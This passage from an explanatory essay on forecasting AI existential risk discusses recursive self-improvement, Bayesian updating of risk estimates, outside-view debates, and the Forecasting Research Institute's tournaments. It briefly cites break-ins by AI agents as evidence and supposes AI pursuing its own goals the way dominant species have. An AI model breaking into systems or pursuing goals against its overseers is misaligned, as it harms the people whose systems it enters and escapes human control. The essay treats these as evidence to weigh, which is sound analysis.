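The fourth feature could increase the risk the most. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 458* that people may soon be able to build a system smart enough to develop its own successor, which would start recursive self-improvement. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he knows the work well but also has a stake in its importance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, automation will expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands.

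Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though it used its own models to rate this. The same month, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Independent evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

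So far this looks like the gradual automation that Narayanan and Kapoor expected, though it is happening quickly. Whether progress is gradual matters because Shah assumed in his low 2019 estimate that a sudden jump in ability was unlikely. He put the risk at around 70 per cent with a jump and at most about 10 per cent without one, so every 5 percentage points added to the chance of a jump adds about 3 points to the total risk.

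### Combining a base rate with new evidence

Bayes' rule, the odds calculation used for the Renzettis' pet, shows how far such evidence should move an estimate. It multiplies the odds that AI is dangerous by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. A base rate of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is ten times more likely if AI is dangerous raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent.

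| Starting estimate | Evidence half as likely if AI is dangerous | Evidence 10 times likelier | Evidence 100 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.005% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 34% | 84% |
| 16.7% (1 in 6) | 9% | 67% | 95% |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Freitas-Groff's range. Two people who start at opposite ends and agree completely about the new evidence can still end up at 0.1 and 67 per cent.

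The ratio is hard to estimate. The break-ins by AI agents are roughly what someone who fears AI would expect, but Shah would expect them too, since he predicted small failures that developers could learn from. If such incidents had a 90 per cent chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 60 per cent chance in a safe one, the ratio would be only 1.5, and a starting estimate of 5 per cent would rise to about 7 per cent. What developers do next may be stronger evidence, because Shah's view also implies that they will fix the underlying causes.

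Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. One who starts from the record of newly dominant species has already allowed for AI pursuing goals, because those species pursue goals too, while one who starts from drugs or cars has not. Similarly, a forecaster might start with a 1 per cent estimate that AI is dangerous, then find three pieces of evidence that are each three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. If the three are independent, they raise the estimate to 21 per cent. If they all result from one fact, such as a fault in how companies train agents, the estimate should rise to only 3 per cent.

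### Misuse of the outside view

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in a 2010 post that people use "outside view" to end a discussion. One person says AI belongs with past inventions, another says it belongs with new species, and both refuse to consider details because that would be taking the inside view. He accepted the outside view for cases that closely resemble earlier ones, such as students predicting when they will finish an essay.

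Freitas-Groff answers that a base rate should be a starting point for discussion. He admits that people can keep swapping reference classes, which forecasters call "reference class tennis", but thinks comparing them at least shows what someone has to believe to get a high or low figure. His results support this modest defence, but they also support Yudkowsky's complaint, since the figures span several orders of magnitude and the choice among them depends on the details of AI.

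Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, proposed in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people stop using the phrase "outside view" and name the method they are using instead. He pointed out that the phrase had spread from reference classes to extending trends, averaging experts' opinions, and distrusting anything that sounds strange. Evidence that base rates improve forecasts doesn't show that all these other habits do. Under his proposal, someone who claims "the outside view says AI will be safe" would have to say something like "few commercial products have caused great harm", which an opponent can check.

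### Why forecasters and AI specialists disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, has studied how people with different starting points respond to the same arguments. In its 2022 tournament, after AI specialists and superforecasters had spent months exchanging arguments, the median specialist still gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

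The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI, mostly specialists in its risks, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that after weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Each side could describe the other's arguments, so misunderstanding explained little of the gap. The two groups also disagreed little about the next few years. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years were fairly close, at 40 and 30 per cent, so much of the dispute was about how soon things could go wrong.

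The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group more often started from what happened to other animals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to long chains of theoretical argument. The two groups therefore used different reference classes, and weeks of discussion gave neither a decisive reason to switch.

The tournament's early results don't settle which group is more likely to be right about long-run risk. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the AI specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. Both groups had badly underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. But across the tournament's short-term questions, the institute found no clear link between how accurate people were and how much long-run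 risk they saw.
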